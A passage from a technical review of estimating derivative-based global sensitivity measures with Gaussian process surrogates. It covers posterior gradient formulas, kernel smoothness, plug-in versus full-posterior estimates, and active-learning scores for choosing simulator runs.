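$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(f'(x), f(x')\right) = \frac{\partial k(x,x')}{\partial x}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}\left(f'(x), f'(x')\right) = \frac{\partial^2 k(x,x')}{\partial x\,\partial x'}.$$

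With several inputs, the same holds for each partial derivative. For the squared exponential kernel, the covariance between the slope along input $i$ at $x$ and the value at $x'$ is

$$-\frac{x_i - x'_i}{\ell_i^2}\,k(x, x').$$

The covariance between the slope at $x$ and the value at $x'$ is positive if input $i$ is larger at $x'$ than at $x$, and negative if it is smaller. It is zero at $x' = x$, so the value at a point alone gives no information about the slope there. The prior variance of the slope is $\sigma_f^2/\ell_i^2$, so a short length-scale means steep slopes.

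Since values and slopes are jointly normal, the conditioning rule from the background section applies unchanged. Let $G$ be the matrix whose row $i$ lists the covariances between the slope along input $i$ at $x_*$ and each observed output. Let $P$ be the prior covariance matrix of the gradient at $x_*$. The posterior mean and covariance of the gradient, as Belakaria and colleagues give them in different notation, are

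$$\mu_\nabla(x_*) = \nabla m(x_*) + G\left(K + \eta^2 I\right)^{-1}(Y - m_X),$$

$$\Sigma_\nabla(x_*) = P - G\left(K + \eta^2 I\right)^{-1}G^{\top}.$$

Neither formula uses observed slopes. The first is the gradient of the GP's posterior mean. It is also a refined finite difference that compares outputs on either side of $x_*$ and gives more weight to nearby ones. The second, like the posterior variance of the function, doesn't depend on the outputs $Y$, and this helps when choosing the next run.

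Inverting $K + \eta^2 I$ takes a number of operations that grows as the cube of the number of runs, but predicting the function already requires this inverse, and the gradient reuses it. With 35 runs and five inputs, each further mean gradient takes 175 multiplications once the kernel derivatives are known, so averaging over 10,000 points takes fewer than two million. Conditioning on observed slopes as well would require a matrix with a row for every output and every slope. It would have 210 rows instead of 35, and inverting it would take 216 times as many operations.

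### A worked example

Take one input, a squared exponential kernel with unit variance and length-scale, a prior mean of zero, and two noiseless runs that return 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. The two outputs have a prior covariance of $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$, so

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.607 \\ 0.607 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1}Y = \frac{1}{0.632}\begin{pmatrix} -0.607 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.960 \\ 1.582 \end{pmatrix}.$$

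The posterior mean of the slope is then

$$\mu'(x) = 0.960\,x\,e^{-x^2/2} - 1.582\,(x-1)\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2}.$$

At $x = 0.5$ this is 0.423 + 0.698 = 1.12. At $x = 3$ it is 0.032 − 0.428 = −0.40.

For the variance, write $c_0$ and $c_1$ for the covariances between the slope at $x$ and the two outputs. The second formula becomes

$$v(x) = 1 - \frac{c_0^2 + c_1^2 - 2(0.607)\,c_0c_1}{0.632}.$$

At $x = 0.5$ the covariances are −0.441 and 0.441, and the variance is 0.01. At $x = 3$ the covariances are −0.033 and −0.271, and the variance is 0.90, only slightly below the prior variance of 1.

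There are two ways to estimate the squared slope from the slope's posterior mean and variance. The plug-in estimate squares the mean and ignores the variance. The full-posterior estimate is the expected value of the squared slope, which equals the squared mean plus the variance.

| $x$ | Mean slope | Variance | Plug-in | Full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.01 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
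| 3 | −0.40 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Halfway between the runs, the slope is almost certain and the two estimates agree. At $x = 0$ the output is known exactly, but the slope has a standard deviation of 0.65 because there is no run on the other side. At $x = 3$ the mean slope is negative because the posterior mean is returning to the prior mean of zero, although neither run is evidence that the function falls there.

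### How smooth the kernel must be

Belakaria and colleagues state the condition as a twice-differentiable kernel and a differentiable mean function. For a stationary kernel, the variance of the difference quotient shows why. If $\rho(h)$ is the correlation between two points a distance $h$ apart, that variance is

$$\frac{2\sigma_f^2\left[1 - \rho(h)\right]}{h^2}.$$

The variance of the difference quotient stays finite as $h$ shrinks only if the correlation falls from 1 like $h^2$, which gives it a rounded peak. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition, since $1 - e^{-h^2/2}$ is close to $h^2/2$ for small $h$. The Laplace kernel, $e^{-r}$, has a sharp peak because its correlation falls like $h$. The variance of the quotient then grows like $2/h$, so no slope exists. Functions drawn from a GP with this kernel are continuous but jagged at every scale.

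The Matérn kernels lie between these two, and the common choices have smoothness parameters 3/2 and 5/2. The table gives each kernel's slope at $x = 0.5$ for the same two runs, again with unit variance and unit length-scale.

| Kernel | Correlation at distance $r$ | Times differentiable | Prior slope variance | Mean slope at 0.5 | Slope variance at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | $e^{-r^2/2}$ | Any number | 1 | 1.12 | 0.01 |
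| Matérn-5/2 | $(1 + \sqrt5 r + 5r^2/3)\,e^{-\sqrt5 r}$ | 2 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 0.27 |
| Matérn-3/2 | $(1 + \sqrt3 r)\,e^{-\sqrt3 r}$ | 1 | 3 | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Laplace | $e^{-r}$ | 0 | Infinite | 0.96 | Infinite |

The mean slope barely changes across the first three kernels, but the variance grows more than 100-fold. Most of the certainty at the midpoint therefore comes from the smoothness assumption, not the two runs. If the true function has sharp transitions, the squared exponential kernel will greatly understate the uncertainty in the slopes.

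The Laplace row also shows that the plug-in estimate can mislead. Between the two runs, the posterior mean under this kernel is the smooth curve $\sinh(x)/\sinh(1)$, so software that differentiates it will return a slope of 0.96 without warning. The plug-in squared slope is 0.92, while the full-posterior value is infinite. One can still use the slope of the mean to describe the fitted curve, but the GP provides no error estimate for it.

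### Plug-in and full-posterior estimates

If the input in the worked example is uniform between 0 and 1, the plug-in DGSM is 1.02 and the full-posterior DGSM is 1.19. If it is uniform between −4.5 and 5.5, most of the range is far from both runs, and the two DGSMs fall to 0.20 and 0.98.

Whether the plug-in or the full-posterior estimate is closer to the true DGSM depends on how the function behaves away from the simulator runs. On the wide range, if the function is the straight line $f = x$, the true DGSM is 1. The plug-in estimate is a fifth of the true value because the posterior mean flattens out away from the data, while the full-posterior estimate is nearly right. If the function instead rises linearly from 0 to 1 between the two runs and is flat everywhere else, the true DGSM is 0.1. The plug-in estimate is then twice the true value, and the full-posterior estimate is ten times the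 true value. The full-posterior estimate was accurate for the straight line only because the prior variance of the slope happened to equal the true squared slope.

If the function were a random draw from the GP, the full-posterior estimate would be right on average, and the plug-in estimate would be too low on average by exactly the average posterior variance of the slope. In screening, a plug-in DGSM that is too low can make an influential input look safe to fix. The full-posterior estimate may instead lead to keeping an input that has no effect, because a finite length-scale leaves some uncertainty about the slope along that input.

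A further problem with the full-posterior estimate is that, with few runs, it ranks inputs almost entirely by length-scale. Under the squared exponential kernel, the expected squared slope along input $i$ returns to $\sigma_f^2/\ell_i^2$ away from the data. The plug-in ranking depends instead on the slopes near the few runs.

*Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* (2013) describes even ten inputs as high-dimensional for common GP models. If ten inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the length-scales are 0.5, two random points are typically about 2.6 length-scales apart, so their correlation is about 0.04. Much of this space is more like $x = 3$ in the worked example than $x = 0.5$.

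Applied work often uses the plug-in estimate, which substitutes the GP's mean slope for the true slope. Belakaria and colleagues compute DGSMs this way, even though their method for choosing runs uses the slope's variance. The main study of DGSM estimation with GPs is De Lozzo and Marrel (2016), *Estimation of the Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Measures Using a Gaussian Process Metamodel*. Kucherenko and Iooss list it, alongside work by Sudret and Mai, as a first step in combining DGSMs with surrogates. According to Lambert and colleagues, De Lozzo and Marrel estimate DGSMs using either the GP mean or GP sample paths.

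A path is a whole function drawn at random from the posterior. If there is no noise, every path passes through the data, but the paths differ between and beyond the data points. One can draw several hundred paths, for example, and compute the DGSM of each as if it were the true function. The average of these DGSMs approaches the full-posterior estimate as the number of paths grows, and their spread shows how uncertain the DGSM is. If input 1 has a larger DGSM than input 2 in 70% of the paths, the posterior probability that input 1 ranks higher is about 70%, given the kernel.

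The variances at single points are not enough to calculate this spread. Lambert and colleagues note that the squared slope at a single point follows a scaled noncentral chi-squared distribution. In the example, it has a mean of 1.06 and a standard deviation of 1.48 at $x = 3$. But slopes at neighbouring points are correlated, so their errors do not average out as independent errors would. A path includes these correlations.

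The closest evidence on which approach works better comes from Sobol indices. Marrel, Iooss and colleagues (2008), in *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel*, compared indices computed from the GP's mean alone with indices computed from the full posterior. With the full posterior, each index is a random variable whose mean serves as the estimate and whose distribution gives a confidence interval. This approach converged better and was more robust on test functions with known answers. Marrel et al. recommend the intervals especially when there are few runs and the surrogate predicts poorly. The result may not fully carry over to DGSMs, because a squared slope is more sensitive than a variance to small, rapid changes in the function.

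An interval computed from random paths covers only some of the possible errors. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) distinguishes between the numerical error of estimating an index from a finite sample of points and the error of replacing the simulator with a surrogate. Evaluating the surrogate at more points reduces the first but not the second. An algorithm for Sobol indices by Le Gratiet and co-workers draws random paths and bootstraps the points, so it can report the surrogate's contribution separately from the total. The 2025 paper assumes that the model is well specified. If the kernel is wrong for the function, the paths are also wrong, and their spread does not reflect the resulting error.

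Engineers can compute both kinds of estimate with Ax, a software library from Meta. Meta's *Source code for ax.utils.sensitivity.derivative_measures* contains one class for the plug-in estimate and one for posterior samples, each with the raw, absolute and squared measures. By default, both average over 10,000 random points. Three details affect how to read the results:

- The helper function for a list of models returns the raw measure of the posterior mean. A user who wants the squared DGSM has to call it separately.
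- The sampling class returns both a variance and a standard error. The variance describes how much the DGSM differs between sampled functions. The standard error is the square root of that variance divided by the number of samples, so it shrinks as one draws more samples, even though the DGSM itself is no better known.
- Bootstrapping is off by default. Switching it on computes extra averages from subsamples of only two points each and mixes them into the reported value. With 100 bootstrap samples, the plug-in result is about as noisy as an average over 200 points, although the software has computed slopes at 10,000.

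### The whole gradient matrix in closed form

For some kernels and input distributions, it is possible to average over the inputs without sampling any points. Wycoff, Binois and Wild (2020), in *Sequential Learning of Active Subspaces*, derived a formula for the full-posterior estimate of every entry of the gradient matrix. With a prior mean of zero, and with $K$ now including the noise variance, it is

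$$\hat C_{ij} = E_{ij} - \mathrm{tr}\left(K^{-1}W_{ij}\right) + Y^{\top}K^{-1}W_{ij}K^{-1}Y.$$

Here $E_{ij}$ is the prior covariance between the slopes along inputs $i$ and $j$, averaged over the input distribution. $W_{ij}$ is the outer product of row $i$ and row $j$ of the matrix $G$ at a point, averaged over the same distribution. It is a square matrix with one row per run.

The first two terms are the average posterior covariance of the slopes. The last term is the average product of the mean slopes, which is the plug-in estimate. In the worked example with the wide range, $E$ is 1 and $W$ has 0.0886 on the diagonal and 0.0345 elsewhere. The formula gives 1 − 0.2142 + 0.1986 = 0.9844, which matches the full-posterior value of 0.98 above.

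Wycoff and colleagues give closed forms of $E_{ij}$ and $W_{ij}$ for squared exponential, Matérn-3/2 and Matérn-5/2 kernels that are products over the inputs. They note that De Lozzo and Marrel had already derived the diagonal entries, which are the DGSMs, but active subspaces also require the off-diagonal entries. Earlier users of active subspaces fitted a surrogate and then changed its inputs slightly at thousands of random points to get slopes, which the formula makes unnecessary. A standard sample average of gradients also requires points drawn from the input distribution. Here that distribution enters only through the integrals, so one can place runs wherever they are most useful.

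With few runs, the uncertainty also affects the directions. Under a product kernel, the prior covariance between slopes along different inputs is zero, so $E$ contributes only to the diagonal. While $E$ dominates, the estimated matrix is nearly diagonal and, if the length-scales differ, its eigenvectors lie close to the original input axes. A function of $x_1 + x_2$ can appear to depend on the two inputs separately until there are enough runs to estimate the off-diagonal entries.

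Marrel and Iooss used active subspaces in nuclear safety to predict the peak temperature of fuel cladding when a reactor loses coolant. They reduced several dozen uncertain inputs to a quarter as many dimensions and built a GP surrogate that remained accurate and gave reliable prediction intervals.

### Uncertainty about the kernel's parameters

So far the length-scale has been fixed at 1. In practice it is estimated from the same few runs, which may not constrain it much. In the worked example, with the prior variance held at 1, the two observed outputs are only 6% more probable under a length-scale of 0.5 than under a length-scale of 1. But far from the data, the full-posterior estimate of the squared slope returns to 4 when the length-scale is 0.5 and to 1 when it is 1.

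Wycoff and colleagues carry this uncertainty through to the eigenvalues of the gradient matrix in four steps:

1. Find the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable.
2. Measure how sharply the log-probability of the outputs curves downward around that peak. A flat peak means that the data hardly constrain the parameters. The curvature gives a covariance matrix for them.
3. Draw many sets of parameters from the normal distribution with that centre and covariance.
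4. Compute the gradient matrix and its eigenvalues for each draw, and keep the middle 95% of the values.

The same draws can give an interval for each DGSM and the share of draws in which one input ranks above another. In a two-input test, the intervals for the eigenvalues narrowed when the number of runs rose from 20 to 40.

The normal approximation is fast, but Wycoff and colleagues acknowledge that it captures the uncertainty less well than sampling from the parameters' full posterior. With few runs, the log-probability may have a long flat ridge or several peaks, and its curvature at one peak does not describe either shape. These intervals also leave out the spread between paths, because each draw of the parameters yields a single expected matrix. A fuller calculation draws the parameters, then a path given those parameters, and computes the DGSMs of that path.

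### Why length-scales are a weaker ranking

A fitted GP has one length-scale per input, so the inputs can be ranked without estimating slopes, starting with the shortest length-scale. This is called automatic relevance determination, and *Active Learning of Linear Embeddings for Gaussian Processes* describes the underlying kernel as widely used to identify the most important inputs. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021) explains how to remove inputs with very large length-scales, and describes such variable selection as attractive for a first pass because it is easy to carry out and interpret.

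As $\ell_i$ grows without limit, the term $(x_i - x'_i)^2/\ell_i^2$ vanishes from the kernel. The GP's values at two designs that differ only in input $i$ then become perfectly correlated, so the GP is constant along that input. Ben Salem, Bachoc and colleagues (2019), in *Gaussian Process-Based Dimension Reduction for Goal-Oriented Sequential Design*, proved that large length-scales correspond to inactive inputs. Their algorithm uses length-scales to split the inputs into influential and inactive ones, then revises the split with a "doubt" function as runs accumulate. The result justifies dropping an input whose length-scale is very large compared with its range, but it does not show which of two inputs with moderate length-scales matters more.

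Wycoff and colleagues show how the order can go wrong with the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.1\sin(20x_1) - 4x_2^2,$$

where both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The first input adds a small, fast ripple and the second a large, slow curve. From 1,000 runs, a GP with a squared exponential kernel obtained length-scales of 0.069 for $x_1$ and 0.37 for $x_2$, which puts $x_1$ first. But $x_1$ accounts for only about 0.3% of the variance. There was no shortage of data here, so more runs would not have corrected the order.

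This happens because the kernel has a separate length-scale for each input but only one variance $\sigma_f^2$ for all of them. A length-scale describes how quickly the output changes direction along an input, and the kernel has no parameter for how small the changes along $x_1$ are. The posterior slopes do reflect the size of these changes. The gradient matrix from the same GP had eigenvalues of 13.63 and 1.30, with eigenvectors almost exactly along $x_2$ and $x_1$ respectively. The exact DGSMs are 21.3 and 2.0, so both eigenvalues are too small by about the same factor, perhaps because the output was rescaled, but their ratio is about right.

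This example favours DGSMs partly because the curve is so large. If the 4 were a 1, the DGSM of $x_2$ would fall to 1.33 while that of $x_1$ would stay at 2.0. The DGSMs would then also rank $x_1$ first, although $x_2$ would still explain about 95% of the variance. As the previous section showed, DGSMs overweight fast ripples, but unlike length-scales, they account for a ripple's height.

Length-scales also do not reflect the input distribution. If an engineer learns that a sheet thickness will vary over only a tenth of its former range, the GP fitted to the existing runs keeps the same length-scale for it. The engineer can, however, use the same GP to recompute the DGSM over the new range and multiply it by the square of that range, without any new runs.

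Length-scales are more useful for setting up a surrogate. In *Sensitivity Prewarping for Local Surrogate Modeling*, Wycoff, Binois and Gramacy (2021) warn that an input's importance does not necessarily decrease as its length-scale grows. But they use length-scales as one way to rescale inputs before fitting local models to large sets of runs. These models predict the output from nearby runs, so they need a measure of distance that reflects how quickly the output changes along each input.

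## Choosing where to evaluate the function

The formulas for GP slopes work for any set of runs, but their accuracy depends on where the runs are. Engineers usually spread runs evenly over the input range, for example with a Latin hypercube or a quasirandom sequence, in which each new point falls into a gap between earlier ones. Belakaria and colleagues find that such designs work well with enough runs but fail when only a few are possible.

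### Why evenly spread points give poor slopes

A GP estimates a slope by comparing outputs at nearby points. Take one input, a squared exponential kernel with unit variance and length-scale, and one noiseless run. A second run at distance $h$ reduces the variance of the slope at either point from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{h^2}{e^{h^2} - 1}.$$

At a tenth of a length-scale this is 0.005, so the slope is almost certain. At two length-scales it is 0.93, so the second run provides almost no information about the slope.

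Evenly spread points are rarely that close together. On a regular grid, $n$ points in $d$ inputs are about $n^{-1/d}$ of each input's range apart. For 35 points, the spacing is 0.17 with two inputs, 0.49 with five and 0.84 with twenty. With five inputs and length-scales of 0.25, neighbouring points are about two length-scales apart.

An even spread also makes the length-scales harder to estimate. Zhang, Cole and Gramacy (2018), in *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates*, drew functions from GPs with known length-scales and tried to recover them from different designs with two to six inputs. With up to five inputs, designs that keep the closest points as far apart as possible did worst, and purely random points did better. Without short distances in the data, the estimated length-scales tend to be too long. An estimate twice the true value makes the prior variance of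 the slope four times too small. With six inputs the order reversed, because spread-out points move to the corners of the input range and the distances between corners become more varied. Zhang and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which a poor estimate leads to poorly chosen runs that reinforce it.

A good design covers the whole input range but includes some runs that are close together. Pairing every run with a close neighbour would leave fewer locations to cover the range, and a DGSM is an average over all of it. Noise also limits how close a pair can be. If each output has an error with standard deviation 0.01, the slope estimated from two runs 0.01 apart has an error with standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with 0.14 for runs 0.1 apart.

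### The active-learning loop

Active learning lets the runs so far determine the next one. It uses an acquisition function, a score for how useful it would be to evaluate the costly function at a given point:

1. Run the simulator at a few starting points.
2. Fit a GP to all the runs so far, including its length-scales.
3. Search the input range for the point with the highest score.
4. Run the simulator there and add the result to the data.
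5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget is used up, then compute the DGSMs from the final GP.

Older scores for choosing the next point were designed for learning the function itself. A common one picks the point where the output has the largest posterior variance. Without noise, that variance is zero at every existing run and small nearby, so this rule avoids the closely spaced points needed to estimate slopes. Belakaria and colleagues were the first to design scores specifically for estimating DGSMs.

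### Predicting what a run would teach

Some of these scores need the look-ahead variance, which is the variance the slope would have after a run that has not happened yet. At a candidate point $x$, let the output have posterior mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the slope along input $i$ have mean $\mu'_i$ and variance $s_i^2$. Write $c_i$ for the posterior covariance between the output and that slope. The slope can then be split into three parts:

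$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \mu'_i + \frac{c_i}{\sigma^2}\left(f(x) - \mu\right) + R_i.$$

The factor $c_i/\sigma^2$ makes the remainder $R_i$ uncorrelated with $f(x)$. Since the output and the slope are jointly normal, $R_i$ is also independent of $f(x)$. The middle term has variance $c_i^2/\sigma^2$, so $R_i$ has variance $s_i^2 - c_i^2/\sigma^2$.

Now suppose the simulator returns $y$. The middle term becomes a known number, and only $R_i$ is still uncertain. Its distribution is the same whatever $y$ was, so the look-ahead variance is

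$$\left(s_i^{\text{new}}\right)^2 = s_i^2 - \frac{c_i^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The observed value shifts only the mean of the slope. If the simulator is noisy, the noise variance is added to $\sigma^2$. The result assumes fixed kernel parameters. In the loop, the next fit may change the length-scales in response to $y$, which would also change the variance.

For the raw slope, this gives three scores, each summed over the inputs:

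- Maximum variance, $\sum_i s_i^2$, is highest where the slopes are most uncertain now.
- Variance reduction, $\sum_i c_i^2/\sigma^2$, is the amount by which a run would reduce that uncertainty.
- Information gain, $\sum_i \log(s_i/s_i^{\text{new}})$, is the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that depends on the logarithm of the standard deviation.

With a single noiseless run and the same kernel as before, the scores depend on the candidate's distance from that run as follows.

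| Distance | Output variance | Slope variance now | Variance reduction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The output variance is highest far from the run, while variance reduction and information gain are highest next to it. Without noise, information gain grows without limit as the distance to the run shrinks.

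With several inputs, the direction of the step matters too. A run very close to an existing one gives the slope only along the line between them. If all length-scales are equal, the total variance reduction is the same in every direction. Information gain, however, is largest for a step along a single input, because that makes one slope almost certain. A diagonal step between two inputs halves the variance of both slopes, for a gain of only 0.69. Choosing runs by information gain therefore tends to produce designs like Morris's, which change one input at a time.

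The maximum variance score can stay high at a point that the simulator has already evaluated, a weakness that the table does not show. At the existing run, the slope variance is 1, as high as anywhere, because a value at a point alone gives no information about the slope there.

### Absolute and squared slopes

Belakaria and colleagues derived the same three scores for the absolute and squared slopes, which makes nine in total. The maximum-variance scores have exact formulas. For one input, leaving out the subscript, they are:

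| Slope | Variance |
|---|---|
| Raw | $s^2$ |
| Absolute | $\mu'^2 + s^2 - m^2$ |
| Squared | $4\mu'^2 s^2 + 2s^4$ |

Here $m$ is the mean of the absolute slope. With $r = \mu'/s$ and $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, it is

$$m = s\sqrt{2/\pi}\,e^{-r^2/2} + \mu'\left(1 - 2\Phi(-r)\right).$$

The squared score is much higher in steep regions. If the slope variance is 0.1, the score is 0.02 where the mean slope is 0 and 3.62 where it is 3. The raw score is 0.1 in both places. The squared score suits the squared DGSM because errors in steep regions affect that measure most.

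The look-ahead is no longer exact for these two targets, because their variances depend on the mean slope, which depends on the value $y$ that the simulator would return. Belakaria and colleagues assume that $y$ will equal the GP's current prediction, so the mean slope does not change.

Information gain needs a further approximation because the entropies have no simple formula. Taking the absolute value of a slope discards its sign, which removes one bit of entropy if both signs are equally likely and none if the sign is already clear. Belakaria and colleagues interpolate between these two cases. They tried two approximations for the squared slope, an accurate one and a cruder one that treats it as normally distributed. The cruder one did slightly better on some problems, probably because it overestimates the gain where uncertainty is high, which leads to more exploration.

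### Tests with 35 runs

Belakaria and colleagues tested the scores on ten standard test functions and three vehicle design problems, each with 2 to 20 inputs. Each test began with five random points, added 30 more and was repeated 50 times from different starting points. They compared the scores with a quasirandom sequence and two scores that aim to learn the function itself. All observations were noiseless, which favours close pairs of points.

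Error here is the root mean square difference between the estimated and true DGSMs. The slope-based scores had consistently lower errors than the comparison methods, and information gain did best on most problems. On one function with six inputs, however, the quasirandom sequence did unusually well. In a few cases the error rose temporarily because a new point in one region changed the GP's fit elsewhere.

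The advantage was clearest on the functions with 15 and 20 inputs, where the comparison methods barely reduced the error over 30 runs. On these functions, maximum variance matched or beat information gain. Belakaria and colleagues suggest that information gain, which accounts only for the next run, picks points too close to existing ones to explore a large space. But they recommend information gain as the default, perhaps combined with maximum variance when there are many inputs.

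Close neighbours are useful, but where they are placed, and in which direction, evidently matters as well. Belakaria and colleagues took a quasirandom sequence and followed each point with a slightly shifted copy, which clearly helped on only one problem. This method halves the number of locations and changes every input at once, so each pair gives the slope in only one direction. The shift also grows with the number of inputs. With a variance of 0.01 per input, a typical shift is 0.14 of the range's width with two inputs and 0.45 with twenty.

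To assess rankings, Belakaria and colleagues used normalised discounted cumulative gain, which equals 1 for a perfect order and penalises mistakes near the top of the list most. Active learning found the right order efficiently, and information gain was again generally best. On two functions, with 6 and 20 inputs, the score fluctuated as runs were added, because several inputs have almost equal DGSMs and tiny changes in the estimates swap their ranks. These swaps matter little in practice, but a single reported ranking doesn't show that the inputs are tied. GP sample paths would show this, because each of two tied inputs would rank above the other in about half of the paths.

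Choosing a point took under a second with maximum variance for the raw slope. With information gain, it took 9 to 28 seconds for the raw slope and 95 to 214 seconds for the squared slope. These times are negligible compared with a crash simulation, but not with one evaluation of a neural network.

### A score for the whole input range

Lambert and colleagues criticise these scores for ignoring how the mean slope would change in the look-ahead, treating the slopes along different inputs as independent, and measuring only the effect of a run at the candidate point itself.

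To deal with the first problem, they draw several possible outputs, called "fantasy" observations, from the GP's posterior at the candidate point, condition a copy of the GP on each, and average the resulting variances.

For the second, they replace the sum of separate variances with the variance of the squared length of the gradient. If the gradient at a point has posterior mean $\mu_\nabla$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_\nabla$, this variance is

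$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\|\nabla f\|^2\right) = 2\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_\nabla^2\right) + 4\mu_\nabla^{\top}\Sigma_\nabla\mu_\nabla.$$

The variance of the gradient's squared length can differ greatly from the sum of the variances of the squared slopes. If two slopes both have mean 1 and variance 0.1, the variances of their squares sum to 0.84, whatever their covariance. The variance of the squared length is 1.59 if the covariance is 0.09, and 0.15 if it is −0.09.

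The new score may not be better for ranking inputs. When the covariance is negative, one slope is probably steep if the other is shallow. Their combined size is then nearly certain and the new score is low, but it is still uncertain which input matters more. Summing the separate variances also doesn't require independence. The sum is the total expected squared error over the inputs, which is the right quantity to minimise if each DGSM matters equally.

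The third change is the most important. Lambert and colleagues draw $N$ points from the input distribution, about 50 for each input, and stack the gradients at all of them into one long vector $Z$. Their global score for a candidate is the expected reduction in the variance of $Z^{\top}Z$:

$$\alpha(x) = \mathrm{Var}\left(Z^{\top}Z\right) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(Z^{\top}Z \mid f(x) = y\right)\right].$$

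Dividing $Z^{\top}Z$ by $N$ gives the sum of all the DGSMs, estimated from the sampled points. The score therefore measures how much a run would reduce the uncertainty of that sum, and it includes the run's effect on slopes far from the candidate.

The covariance matrix of $Z$ has $Nd$ rows and columns. With 15 inputs and 750 points, it has 11,250 rows and about 127 million entries, which take up a gigabyte. Lambert and colleagues reduce this with a block approximation. They group the sampled points into clusters of near neighbours, keep the covariances within each cluster and set those between clusters to zero. With ten equal clusters, a tenth of the entries remain.

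The approximation relies on the covariance between slopes fading with distance, and Lambert and colleagues give a bound on its error. They write that more clusters generally tighten this bound, but their formula implies the opposite. A single cluster has no error, and each further split discards more covariances. It is therefore better to use the largest clusters that fit in memory, as they also advise when the exact variance is infeasible to compute.

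### Tests with larger budgets

For a function with $d$ inputs, Lambert and colleagues started with $5d$ points from a quasirandom sequence and added $10d$ more, which makes 225 evaluations for 15 inputs. They repeated each test 30 times. The functions included three that Belakaria and colleagues used and one drawn at random from a GP, so the GP's assumptions hold exactly for that one.

The global score consistently gave the most accurate DGSMs. The local scores based on the length of the gradient came next, followed by those that sum separate variances. A plot of the chosen points for a function of two inputs helps explain this ranking. Local maximum variance put points on the boundary and often chose the same point again. Local variance reduction often added points in pairs or small clusters. The global score concentrated points in regions with informative slopes but still explored the rest.

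The advantage was smaller for total Sobol indices. The new scores were about as accurate as the alternatives and sometimes better, but in some cases adding random points gave the best result. The differences between methods also shrank as the number of inputs grew. Lambert and colleagues attribute this to the test functions, which a GP can approximate well from $15d$ evenly spread points.

On the Ishigami function, a standard test with three inputs, the surrogate learned the slope along the second input much faster with the global score than with quasirandom points. Both methods did only modestly well on the less influential slopes, but this barely affects the error measure. With Lambert and colleagues' constants, the true DGSMs are 2.79, 24.5 and 2.75, so a 10% error in the second contributes almost as much to the average error as estimating the third to be zero. A low error therefore shows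 mainly that the largest DGSMs are accurate. It is a weak test of screening, which depends on the small ones.

Lambert and colleagues also applied the global score to BUVARD-MES, a model for designing strips of vegetation that keep pesticides from running off fields into rivers. They used a simplified version with seven inputs for a vineyard catchment in the Beaujolais region of France. Two of the inputs describe the soil and depend on each other, and many combinations of them are physically impossible. To avoid evaluating the model at these combinations, they multiplied the score by a penalty that falls smoothly to zero outside the possible region. Because the model is slow, they ran only 10 repeats. They report good estimates of both DGSMs and total indices from few runs. However, the usual bound linking these measures does not apply to the two soil inputs, because it assumes that inputs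 are independent.

### Why the papers disagree about global scores

Belakaria and colleagues also tried global versions of their scores and concluded that they were not worth the computation. Global variance reduction did about as well as the local version, and global information gain did worse. In contrast, Lambert and colleagues found their global score best, though the two studies differ in several ways.

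| | Belakaria and colleagues | Lambert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 5 | $5d$ |
| Added points | 30 | $10d$ |
| Total with 3 inputs | 35 | 45 |
| Total with 15 inputs | 35 | 225 |
| Global score | Average of separate variance reductions or information gains | Reduction in the variance of the total |

Belakaria and colleagues compute the benefit at each sampled point separately and then average, rather than computing it for the global scores themselves. This leaves out the covariances between points, which can make up most of the uncertainty in a DGSM. For example, if the squared slopes at 100 points have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the covariances account for 98% of the variance of their average.

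That may explain part of the disagreement, but another comparison suggests it is not the whole reason. Wycoff and colleagues had earlier proposed a score called Trace for learning active subspaces. It is the variance, over the possible outcomes of the next run, of the estimated sum of the DGSMs. Writing $Q$ for that sum, the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[\mathrm{Var}(Q \mid y)\right] = \mathrm{Var}_y\left(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid y]\right).$$

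The left side is the global score of Lambert and colleagues, apart from a constant factor and the use of sampled points. The right side is Trace. With the same GP and enough sampled points, the two scores should therefore lead to the same choice of run. Trace also has a closed form that requires neither fantasies nor a huge matrix.

Trace has a mixed record. Wycoff and colleagues tested it on quadratic functions with up to eight inputs, using the same budget of $5d$ plus $10d$ runs. In some cases, Trace was barely better than random points at finding the active subspace. Two scores that track the whole gradient matrix did better. Belakaria and colleagues compared all three scores with their own information gain criterion on three problems, and information gain estimated the DGSMs more accurately.

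*Gradient-based active learning for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, a conference abstract by Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2026), lists the maximum-variance and variance-reduction scores from the earlier paper among its methods, but not information gain, which did best in that paper. Its results show that a global score can beat local variance scores, but not that it beats the best local score.

The number of starting runs probably matters too. With 15 inputs, Belakaria and colleagues had to estimate 15 length-scales from five runs, while Lambert and colleagues had 75. A global score uses the length-scales to predict how a run in one place will affect slopes everywhere else, so errors in them are likely to make it less reliable than a local score. For a few dozen runs, the evidence favours local information gain. With $5d$ starting runs or more, a global score is worth trying, and Trace is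 the one that takes less computation.

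## Sensitivity measures computed on networks without a surrogate

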